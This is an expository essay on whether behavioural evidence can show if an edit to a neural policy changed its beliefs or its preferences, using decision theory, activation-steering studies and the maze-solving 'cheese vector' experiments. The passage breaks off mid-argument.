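# Whether behaviour can show that an edit to a policy changed its beliefs or its preferences

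## Policies, beliefs, preferences and edits

Researchers can change how a trained neural network behaves by altering the numbers inside it. People tend to describe the change as they would in a person, saying that the network now believes something new or wants something new. These are different claims, but both may fit all the behaviour anyone has observed. For example, if a network trained to walk through mazes takes a different route after an edit, either a new belief or a new desire could explain it. Economists and philosophers have long faced the same difficulty with people, whose beliefs and desires they also infer from behaviour, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

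### Policies and decision processes

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An agent doesn't need to think to have a policy. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees has one. This is a *reactive policy*, meaning that it has no memory and its action depends only on the current observation. Once a roadworks sign is out of sight, a driver with a reactive policy drives on as if there had been no sign.

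Engineers usually obtain a network's policy by training, which means letting the network act in many situations and adjusting it when it does badly. The *training distribution* is that range of situations and how often each one occurs. Training directly shapes only what the policy does within that range, so two policies can act the same way in every training situation and still differ in a new one.

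The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents it as the common framework for work in economics and machine learning on inferring preferences from choices. The process has a set of possible world states $s$ and a set of actions $a$ available to the agent. Transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ give the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next.

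The reward function is a preference, since it records how much the agent values what happens. The discount factor is also a preference, because it describes the agent's patience. Transition probabilities are harder to classify. They are facts about the world, but an agent that plans ahead must have its own estimate of them, which may be wrong. That estimate is a belief about the effects of the agent's actions. Economists call the assumption that it matches the true probabilities *rational expectations*. An agent that sees only part of the state also needs a belief about the state itself. For example, a robot in front of a closed door has to assign some probability to the door being locked.

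### How beliefs and preferences combine into a choice

An agent that is unsure of the state can rank its actions by *expected utility*. It takes the utility of an action in each possible state, weights it by its own probability for that state, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $P$ represents the beliefs and $U$ the preferences. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) writes that economists routinely assume this about people who act on partial information. He also points out that the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived the rule in 1954 do not require the probabilities to be accurate. A person can therefore maximise expected utility even with very inaccurate beliefs.

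Two functions summarise consequences that extend over time. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it acts as well as possible. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward it can expect from $s$ if it takes action $a$ first and acts as well as possible after that.

$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

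Each definition leans on the other, but because $\beta$ is less than 1, exactly one pair of functions satisfies both.

$Q$ combines rewards and probabilities into a single number. Leaving discounting aside, an action with a $Q$ of 5 may lead to a certain prize worth 5, or to what the agent estimates is an even chance of a prize worth 10. If $Q$ changes, either the rewards or the probabilities may be responsible.

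The simplest rule for turning $Q$ into behaviour is to take the best action, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. The other common rule is *softmax*, under which better actions are only more probable:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, and $\sigma$ sets how random its choices are. A smoothed maximum also replaces the ordinary one in $V$. With two actions worth 2 and 1, an agent with a $\sigma$ of 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 takes it almost always. The frequencies of a softmax agent's actions therefore show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best, while a best-action agent's choices show only which is best.

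Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists derive this formula from different assumptions. The economists' agent always takes its best action, but its choices look random because the observer cannot see part of its reward. The computer scientists' agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The two agents have identical choice probabilities even though their preferences differ.

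### The umbrella

Suppose a woman who used to leave her umbrella at home now takes it almost every morning. She may have come to expect rain, or to like carrying the umbrella. Examples like this go back to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who in 1957 raised the underlying problem for attempts to define mental states by behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviorism gives the usual form of their point, which is that a desire to stay dry will make you carry an umbrella only if you believe it might rain, and the belief will make you carry it only if you want to stay dry.

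Suppose she loses 10 units of utility if she gets soaked and 2 if she carries the umbrella. At first she puts the chance of rain at 0.1, so taking the umbrella changes her expected utility by 1 − 2 = −1, and under softmax with a $\sigma$ of 1 she takes it on 27 per cent of mornings. If she instead puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and nothing else changes, the umbrella's advantage is 6 − 2 = 4, and she takes it on 98 per cent of mornings. If she still puts the chance of rain at 0.1 but enjoys carrying the umbrella, gaining 3 units rather than losing 2, its advantage is 1 + 3 = 4, and she again takes it on 98 per cent of mornings.

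These two explanations are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed, including the occasional morning when she leaves the umbrella behind. Observing more mornings of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

The observer would instead like *identifiability*, which holds when the data and stated assumptions leave only one explanation, up to differences that do not matter. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the observer is entitled to assume that a soaking lowers her utility by 10, that carrying the umbrella lowers it by 2 and that $\sigma$ is 1, then the 98 per cent figure fixes her chance of rain at 0.6. But the observer did not learn any of those assumptions by watching her leave the house.

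Adding 100 to every one of her utilities changes nothing she would do in any situation. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) counts two reward functions as behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task, and treats any remaining ambiguity as a matter of representation only. Expecting rain and liking the umbrella are not equivalent in this sense, because they would lead her to act differently if she trusted a forecast of certain sunshine.

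| Situation | She expects rain | She likes carrying it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mornings | ahead by 4, takes it 98% of the time | ahead by 4, takes it 98% of the time |
| Trusted forecast of no rain | behind by 2, takes it 12% of the time | ahead by 3, takes it 95% of the time |

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which misled experimental economists into inferring a taste for fairness. Manski calculated the best offer for six imaginary proposers, each with one of two utility functions (selfish or equally concerned with both payoffs) and one of three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish. If all four learned that the other player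 would accept anything, the selfish proposers would offer nothing and the fair-minded ones would still offer half.

### Two senses of "edit"

A *belief-utility pair* is a set of beliefs and preferences that, together with a rule for choosing, yields a given policy. A *belief edit* is a change to the network that alters only the beliefs in such a pair, and a *preference edit* alters only the preferences. Raising the woman's estimate of the chance of rain from 0.1 to 0.6 is like a belief edit, and making her enjoy carrying the umbrella instead of disliking it is like a preference edit.

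Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come close to these definitions in experiments on language models that make medical diagnoses. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, separately, for its decision. They then estimate the weights on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explain the model's decisions. They need the stated probability because the same decision fits different weights under different beliefs. For example, if deferral is not an option, a model that diagnoses illness may put the chance of illness at 60 per cent and treat both errors as equally bad, or put it at 30 per cent and treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

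Yamin and colleagues then try to change only the model's probabilities or only its costs, by giving it a probability or telling it which costs to adopt in a prompt. They compare its new decisions with a calculation that replaces the one they targeted and holds the other fixed. Because a prompt about probabilities might also change the costs, part of their method checks whether it does. The same caution applies to changes inside a network, where the experimenter's aim does not determine whether an edit changed beliefs or preferences.

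Physically, an edit is a change to some numbers, and it can be described without mentioning beliefs or preferences. Engineers may alter the *weights*, the network's stored parameters, in which case the change persists. They may also alter the *activations*, the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input, but this change lasts only while they keep applying it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, describes activation steering, the common method of editing activations. The experimenter picks a direction in the space of activations, often the difference between the activations that go with two kinds of behaviour, then scales it and adds it to the activations while the network runs.

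Whether an edit counts as a change in beliefs or in preferences depends on how researchers interpret it, and they have interpreted much the same operation both ways. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, added vectors to the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to steer it towards personas such as a psychopathic one. They interpreted each vector as raising the model's prior probability for that persona, and their formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's answer probabilities on held-out data. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction that predicted which of two tasks a model would choose, and called it a preference vector. In Gemma-3-27B, they added the vector to the model's activations on the text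 of one task and subtracted it from those on the other. Going from a strong push against a task to a strong push in its favour raised the model's rate of choosing it from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

Neither result requires the label its discoverers chose. Bigelow and colleagues model steering as an amount added to the log odds between two concepts. Under softmax, the log odds between two actions are the difference in their $Q$ values divided by $\sigma$, so the same addition to the log odds between two answers could equally be a change in how much the model values them. Gilg and colleagues have better support for their label than the choices alone, because the vector's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reversed when the model played an evil persona. But the same vector also separated true statements from false ones, by nearly two standard deviations in that model. They take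 this as a sign that the vector generalises, though it could also mean that the vector is partly about belief.

An edit may be neither a belief edit nor a preference edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors that steer a language model towards a particular task. When the experimenters kept the task and swapped the output labels, unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of the steering did not reverse. The paper does not settle what the vector does, but this result counts against the idea that steering gives the model a new belief about which task it faces, because a model with such a belief should have adapted to the new labels.

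### Why the label matters

Someone who calls a change a belief edit or a preference edit is making a prediction about situations nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust state that two reward functions can produce the same policy under one set of transition probabilities and different policies under another. This matters to economists because they want to forecast the effects of measures with no close precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, long one of the highest in the world. Someone who has edited a network faces much the same problem when the network is given inputs outside its training distribution.

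The difference also affects how to correct the agent. If an edit made a policy expect something false, good evidence to the contrary should undo the new behaviour, whereas a new preference would remain. Stubborn beliefs make this test less reliable, because an implanted belief that withstands every challenge can look much like a preference from the outside. Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted facts in language models and counted resistance to direct challenge as one mark of a deeply held belief. Training on generated documents consistent with the implanted fact often produced beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge.

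A reactive policy raises a different difficulty because it has no memory. It can respond to the evidence only while observing it. If it returns to the edited behaviour a moment later, this may show only that it could not store the correction.

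## A maze-solving network whose edit can be read two ways

This problem arose in 2023 with a network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that by altering the network's activations, they could make the mouse ignore a piece of cheese or walk to a place they chose. They described this as redirecting the network's goals. A commenter asked why they spoke of goals, when they might only have changed where the network believed the cheese was. The same group published fuller measurements that October in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

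### The mouse and the corner

The group used a network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue something their trainers did not intend. In training, the cheese always lay within a five-by-five-square region in the top-right corner of the maze. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes.

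The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. It has no memory, so its policy is reactive.

When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner part at a square they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. It did so more often when the cheese was fewer steps from the decision square. It also did so more often when the cheese was closer in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps, although the walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to how soon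 the mouse can arrive. The mouse was also more likely to go to cheese near the corner. In one maze it made a detour of four squares for cheese, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese that was further from the corner.

An observer could explain these refusals in two ways even before anyone edits the network. The mouse may care less about cheese far from the corner, or the network may be worse at detecting cheese there.

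### Subtracting the cheese

The group made all its edits at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer's 32,768 activations form 128 grids, known as *channels*. Each grid has 16 rows and 16 columns, and its cells roughly correspond to places in the maze.

For the first experiment they ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the picture and once without. They called the difference between the two sets of activations the *cheese vector*:

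$$v = A_{\text{cheese}}(\text{start}) - A_{\text{no cheese}}(\text{start})$$

They then subtracted $v$ from the layer's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. At the starting square, subtracting $v$ from $A_{\text{cheese}}$ leaves exactly $A_{\text{no cheese}}$, so the later layers receive the same input as they would in a maze with no cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations change and the cancellation is no longer exact.

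Across 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. When the group added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse's movements became somewhat incoherent, so general damage to the network doesn't fully explain the cheese vector's effect. The experiment shows that the later layers depend on something in these activations to send the mouse to the cheese, and that an experimenter can remove it without ruining the mouse's ability to navigate.

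The edited network's behaviour does not establish whether it stopped registering the cheese or stopped valuing it. Mini and colleagues lean towards the view that it is blind to the cheese. They found that the edited network, with the cheese present, often behaved the same as the unedited network did when the cheese had been removed. But a mouse that is indifferent to cheese would also behave as if there were none. In a few mazes the behaviour differed, which is equally strong evidence against complete blindness and complete indifference.

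Two other results favour the belief reading somewhat. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position, whereas a mouse that had lost its taste for cheese should have ignored it everywhere. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it also had almost no effect. If the vector acts on the network's ability to detect cheese at one location, as Grietzer had suggested, adding it would only repeat information the network already had. A stronger taste for cheese ought to have made some difference, because the unedited mouse still passed up cheese in many mazes.

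Neither result rules out a change in preferences. The mouse might have stopped valuing cheese in one small part of the maze, and its taste for cheese might already have been as strong as the network could make it. These preferences would be odd, but rejecting them for that reason requires an assumption about which preferences are plausible, and that assumption does not come from the mouse's movements.

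Mini and colleagues used both kinds of description for vectors they had made in much the same way. They built a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that the mouse could reach its extreme top-right square, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, though subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. They suggest that the vector raises the priority the policy gives to the corner, which is a preference reading. But the two mazes differed only in layout, so the vector might equally have led the network to represent the route there as open.

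### Moving the target

Grietzer found that one of the channels the cheese vector affected, channel 55, had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese, and the rest of its behaviour seemed unchanged. The group wondered whether it had found part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese.

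Turner guessed that moving the positive values would move the mouse. The group picked a place in the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. They left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese, but this worked reliably only when the place was in the upper right. For the largest mazes, one of the group guessed that editing eleven such channels together would succeed about half the time for the top left and about 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right, but had not measured the success rates.

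Mini and colleagues later measured the effect by scoring each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gave to the moves on the direct route there. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. A score of 0.647 on a ten-step route means about a 1 per cent chance of walking it without a wrong turn or pause, although a mouse that wanders can still get there. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese.

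This experiment shows that the later layers use the position of a high value in channel 55 to direct the mouse. The mouse may go there because the network registers cheese there, or because the network now values being there whether or not there is cheese.

The group's score covers only the moves that lead to the square, so it doesn't measure what the mouse does after it arrives and finds nothing. Even if the mouse stayed there, it would be hard to tell whether the edit had changed its beliefs or its preferences, because the experimenters fix the activation again at every step and might be renewing a false belief each time the picture contradicted it.

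A later experiment with several targets has the same ambiguity. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. In a test maze where it could go straight to any of them, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. After the experimenters added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects things, and the thesis proposes that the edit imitates a later stage of the game. If so, the network may have been registering that it already had the blue key. The agent would also have switched if it had come to prefer green keys. The thesis also warns that an edit like this may work through a different mechanism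 from the one the network normally uses to choose its target. The same could be true of the maze network, so the success of an edit is weak evidence of what the edited activations normally do.

### Swapping activations between mazes

The group's third experiment tested whether the eleven channels carry the location of the cheese. If they carry nothing else, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the mouse's behaviour should change. The group made these replacements in 30 mazes and averaged the change in the action probabilities over every square the mouse could occupy. For comparison, they did the same with eleven other channels picked at random.

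| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze picked at random, cheese usually elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. But Turner thought the figures were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The 0.88 per cent should have been close to zero, and it was higher than the figure for the comparison channels, about which the group had made no claim. Turner and colleagues suggest that they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. Channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and 0.31 per cent when it was not, while channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06 per cent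 in both cases. They also point out that many tiny changes could produce the same average as a large change at a few important squares.

Mini and colleagues got a clearer result by looking only at decision squares. Over 200 mazes, replacing the activations changed the mouse's most likely move 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though the 11 per cent suggests that they carry something else too.

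This is good evidence about which information the channels carry, but a belief about where the cheese is and a desire to go there would both carry that information. In an unedited maze, the cheese's location is also where any desire for cheese would draw the mouse. Bringing in activations from another maze moves both together.

### The exchange in the comments

A commenter on the forum post asked why the group described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. The commenter thought a belief was at least as likely, because when someone moves the cheese, the most obvious change is to the agent's model of where it is.

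Grietzer answered that several channels encode the cheese's location, and that each seems to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Fixing an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as fixing one in channel 55, but the effect of channel 42 was very different and seemed confined to certain parts of the maze. He thought of each channel as a perceptual gate to a slightly different cheese-seeking computation. This suggests that the later layers use different channels in different ways. It is weaker evidence that the channels themselves are motivation, since a channel that activates when cheese is in a certain place could be supplying information about its location to a desire encoded in later layers.

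Turner replied that he would count changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as part of redirecting its motivation to seek cheese. By motivation he meant roughly the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some region of the maze, where the region follows the cheese if there is any. Under this definition, editing a belief is one way of editing a motivation. His answer is therefore compatible with the commenter's description of channel 55, and the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "motivation". In Turner's sense, a false forecast that leads a woman to take her umbrella also edits her motivation, even though her tastes haven't changed.

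Turner added that motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that are not themselves motivational, and that people may find this strange when they first see it. The commenter agreed. A network like this may not have separate beliefs and preferences at all, in which case neither label would be right.

The commenter still thought the difference mattered, because editing beliefs would not give *scalable control*, which is control that keeps working as agents become more capable. If an agent is clever and makes complicated plans, an experimenter who changes its picture of the world cannot reliably predict what kind of thing it will do. Other parts of the agent might allow scalable control, for example to make it pet all the cats in the environment, and the commenter would call those parts its values. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give scalable control, but said he was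 mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured.

The commenter's distinction is hard to apply to the maze network because the mouse can only walk to the cheese or leave it alone. Believing that the cheese is in a certain place and wanting to be in that place therefore lead to the same moves. An agent that could also store cheese, trade it or hide it from rivals might respond to a false belief about where the cheese is in many ways, depending on its plans.

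## Why the same actions fit many pairs of beliefs and preferences

Watching the mouse in more mazes like the ones it trained on would not have settled whether the edit changed its beliefs or its preferences. Even an observer who knew the exact probability of every action in every training situation could usually explain an edited policy either by new beliefs or by new preferences. A simplified maze with a single fork shows why.

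### Two edits at one fork

Suppose the mouse believes that cheese worth $c$ lies down the left path with probability $p$, and otherwise down the right path. The right path also leads to a corner worth $k$. Going left may have some extra value $v$ of its own, if the mouse likes that path. The advantage of going left is then

$$pc+v-(1-p)c-k$$

Before the edit, $p=0.1$, $c=1$, $k=0.5$ and $v=0$. The advantage of left is −1.3, and under softmax with $\sigma=1$ the mouse goes left 21 per cent of the time. After an experimenter edits the network, the mouse goes left 57 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of +0.3. A belief edit that raised $p$ to 0.9 would have this effect, because 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. So would a preference edit that raised $v$ to 1.6, because 0.1 + 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.3.

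The observer might try to separate the two by watching the mouse at forks where the corner is worth more or less.

| Value of the corner | Goes left before the edit | After raising $p$ to 0.9 | After raising $v$ to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 14% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 6% | 23% | 23% |

The last two columns agree for every value of the corner. The preference edit adds 1.6 to the advantage of left. The belief edit adds $2c(0.9-0.1)$, or $1.6c$, where $c$ is the value of the cheese, so the two amounts are equal when the cheese is worth 1. A fork with cheese worth 2 would distinguish the two edits, but the mouse may never have encountered one. For instance, the cheese always earned a reward of 10 in the real maze network's training. Further training on the same mazes couldn't favour either edit, because both produce the same actions and so the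 same rewards.

These are only two of the possible explanations. With the cheese worth 1, any $p$ and $v$ for which $2p+v=1.8$ give the same behaviour at every one of these forks. The mouse might now think the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and have gained a taste for the left path ($p=0.5$, $v=0.8$). Or it might be certain that the cheese is on the left and slightly dislike going there ($p=1$, $v=-0.2$). If the observer is also unsure what the cheese is worth to the mouse, even more pairs fit, because a larger utility can make up for a smaller probability. Watching a million forks would give a very accurate estimate of $2p+v$, but not of $p$ or $v$ separately.

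### A matching reward for every belief edit

The same thing happens in any Markov decision process. Let $p(s'|s,a)$ again stand for the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to, and suppose a belief edit replaces them with $p'(s'|s,a)$. The reward $r$ stays the same. The edited agent has a new value function $V'$ and new action values $Q'$:

$$Q'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p'(s'|s,a)\,V'(s')$$

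Now take a second agent that keeps the old beliefs $p$ but has a different reward:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}V'(s')\,[p'(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)]$$

The added term is a bonus for each action, equal to how much better its expected consequences are under the new beliefs than under the old ones. The bonus is negative if they are worse and zero if the edit did not change them.

To check that the second agent behaves like the first, suppose that its value function is also $V'$. Its action values are then

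$$r'(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V'(s')=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p'(s'|s,a)\,V'(s')=Q'(s,a)$$

The terms containing the old beliefs cancel. The highest $Q'$ in each state is $V'$ by definition, so the supposition is consistent. Only one pair of functions can satisfy the second agent's two equations, so $V'$ and $Q'$ are its true values. Since the two agents have the same action values, they have the same policy, whether they take the best action or choose by softmax. For softmax, the smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one in the argument.

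At the fork, the formula gives a bonus of 0.8 for going left and −0.8 for going right. Only the difference between these bonuses affects the choice, and it equals the 1.6 found above.

The bonus is less obvious when the agent can try again. Suppose a robot stands in front of a stuck door. The room beyond is worth 10 to it, walking away is worth 6, and its discount factor is 0.9. If a push fails, it can choose again. It takes the best action and doesn't learn from failed pushes. At first it thinks a push has a 0.1 chance of opening the door. Pushing once and then leaving would be worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.76, so it walks away.

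If an edit raises the robot's estimate to 0.9, standing at the door becomes worth 8.90 and the robot pushes, expecting to get through almost at once. The matching preference edit leaves the estimate at 0.1 and gives the robot a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 × (10 − 8.90) = 0.79 for every push. Standing at the door is again worth 8.90, and the robot again pushes until the door opens. It now expects a long wait, but the rewards for pushing make up for the delay.

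Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a more general result for softmax agents. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They showed that for any softmax policy, any beliefs about the effects of actions and any choice of value function, exactly one reward function yields that policy and those values:

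$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $v(s)$ is the value we choose for each state, no longer the mouse's preference for the left path. If we set $v = V'$ and use the edited policy with the old beliefs, we recover the matching reward.

### A reward that works with any beliefs

Setting $v(s)$ to zero in every state gives a much simpler reward. With a $\sigma$ of 1, it is the logarithm of the policy itself:

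$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$$

If every state is worth zero, the agent has nothing to gain from reaching one state rather than another. Its beliefs about what its actions lead to then drop out of the calculation, and $Q(s,a)$ is simply $\log\pi(a|s)$. Softmax turns these action values back into the original probabilities. The value of each state is the smoothed maximum:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a|s)}=\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=\log 1=0$$

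So the states really are worth zero. At the fork, the edited mouse would get a reward of −0.55 for going left and −0.85 for going right, again a difference of 0.3. It would go left 57 per cent of the time even if it thought left led off a cliff, because it wouldn't care about anything after the turn.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this reward always fits a softmax agent's behaviour as well as the true reward does. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimate and warn that it differs from the true reward by the value the agent expects from the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted.

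An equally simple reward fits an agent that always takes its best action. The reward is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other. Every state is then worth the same to the agent, so its beliefs again make no difference to what it does.

Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any belief about the effects of actions. For any edit, it also can't rule out that only preferences changed, because the logarithm of the old policy can serve as the old reward and the logarithm of the new policy as the new one. For example, no movement of the mouse could disprove the claim that every edit to the maze network changed only what the mouse wanted. Because a change in preferences can explain any edit, the fact that it can explain a particular edit is no evidence that the explanation is true.

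### Counting the unknowns

Counting free parameters, the numbers that can vary independently, gives a sense of how much a policy leaves undetermined about the beliefs and preferences behind it. A small problem with 10 states and 4 actions serves as an example.

| | How to count | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | one for each of 40 state-action pairs | 40 |
| Beliefs about transitions | ten probabilities for each pair, which must sum to 1 | 360 |
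| Discount factor | | 1 |
| Total to infer | | 401 |
| Policy | four probabilities in each state, which must sum to 1 | 30 |

Rawat and Rust's printed formula gives 431 unknowns instead of 401 because it counts all ten transition probabilities for each state-action pair, though the tenth follows from the other nine, and only three of the four rewards in each state. Either way, the observer has to work out more than 400 numbers from 30. Both counts also assume that the observer knows the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the observer doesn't know how well the agent pursues its reward, even more explanations fit the same behaviour.

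If the observer knew the beliefs and the discount factor, 40 unknown rewards would remain, which is still ten more than the policy can determine. Cao and colleagues identify the ten missing numbers as the values of the ten states. More data would not supply them. A softmax agent takes every action some of the time, so if it can get from any state to any other, an observer who watches for long enough can learn its policy exactly, but even the exact policy leaves those ten numbers unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that no other ambiguity remains once the beliefs and discount factor are known.

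It works like a deposit. For each state $s$, pick any amount $h(s)$. Pay the agent that amount when it enters the state and take it back when it leaves, with an adjustment for discounting:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)-h(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$$

Over a lifetime the added rewards cancel, except for a term set by the starting state, which the agent can't affect, so it has no reason to act differently. But the added rewards are averages that depend on the transition probabilities $p$. If $p$ changes while the rewards stay the same, they may no longer cancel. The original and altered reward functions can then favour different actions, so they aren't just the same preferences in different units. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two reward functions on states lead to the same optimal policies in every task only if they differ by a constant.

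A softmax policy is also more informative than one that always takes the best action. *Human irrationality* (2021) constructs a problem with two states and two actions in which the best policy is the same for every possible value of one reward parameter. The behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action therefore carries no information about this parameter, but the choice frequencies of a softmax agent reveal it completely. This result assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities. An observer who doesn't know them still faces the problem at the fork, even with the choice frequencies.

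If the observer knew the reward and the discount factor instead, 360 numbers describing the beliefs would remain unknown. This count doesn't show that a change in beliefs can imitate a change in preferences more easily than the reverse, because it leaves out the limits on the parameters. Rewards can be arbitrarily large, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

### Preference edits that no belief can match

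Every belief edit has a matching preference edit, but some preference edits have no matching belief edit. Suppose that in the fork example the cheese is still worth 1 but the corner is worth 1.5. Even if the mouse is certain that the cheese is on the left, the advantage of left is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so no belief about the cheese can make left the better choice or make the mouse go left more than 38 per cent of the time. A preference edit can exceed that limit. With $p$ still at 0.1, raising $v$ to 2.6 makes the mouse go left 57 per cent of the time.

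An observer who saw this, and who knew how much the mouse valued the cheese and the corner before the edit, could conclude that the edit had changed more than the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. But the edit might still have changed only beliefs. Suppose the mouse can also be wrong about the way to the corner, and thinks with probability $q$ that the left path leads there. The advantage of going left is then $(2p-1)c+(2q-1)k$. With $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at one third, this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the mouse goes left 57 per cent of the time without any change in its preferences.

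Even a mouse that is certain both prizes are on the left has an advantage of only 2.5 and goes left 92 per cent of the time. To explain a higher figure by beliefs alone, the observer would have to suppose that the mouse expects another prize there. How far differences in beliefs can produce the same behaviour as differences in preferences therefore depends on what the observer allows the agent to be wrong about.

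For a single choice, an action is best under some belief about the state of the world if and only if no *mixture* *strictly dominates* it. A mixture is a rule for picking among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and it strictly dominates an action if it has a higher expected utility in every possible state. Pearce (1984) showed this result in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* for players who are unsure what their opponents will do, but it also holds when the unknown is the state of the world.

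At the fork with the more valuable corner, going left is worth 1 if the cheese is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. Going right is worth 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Right is better in both states, so it dominates left. If the corner may also be on the left, right no longer dominates, because when both the cheese and the corner are on the left, going left is worth 2.5 and going right is worth nothing.

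The condition refers to mixtures because an action can be worse than a mixture in every state without being worse than any one action in every state. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, gives payoffs that could easily describe a mouse:

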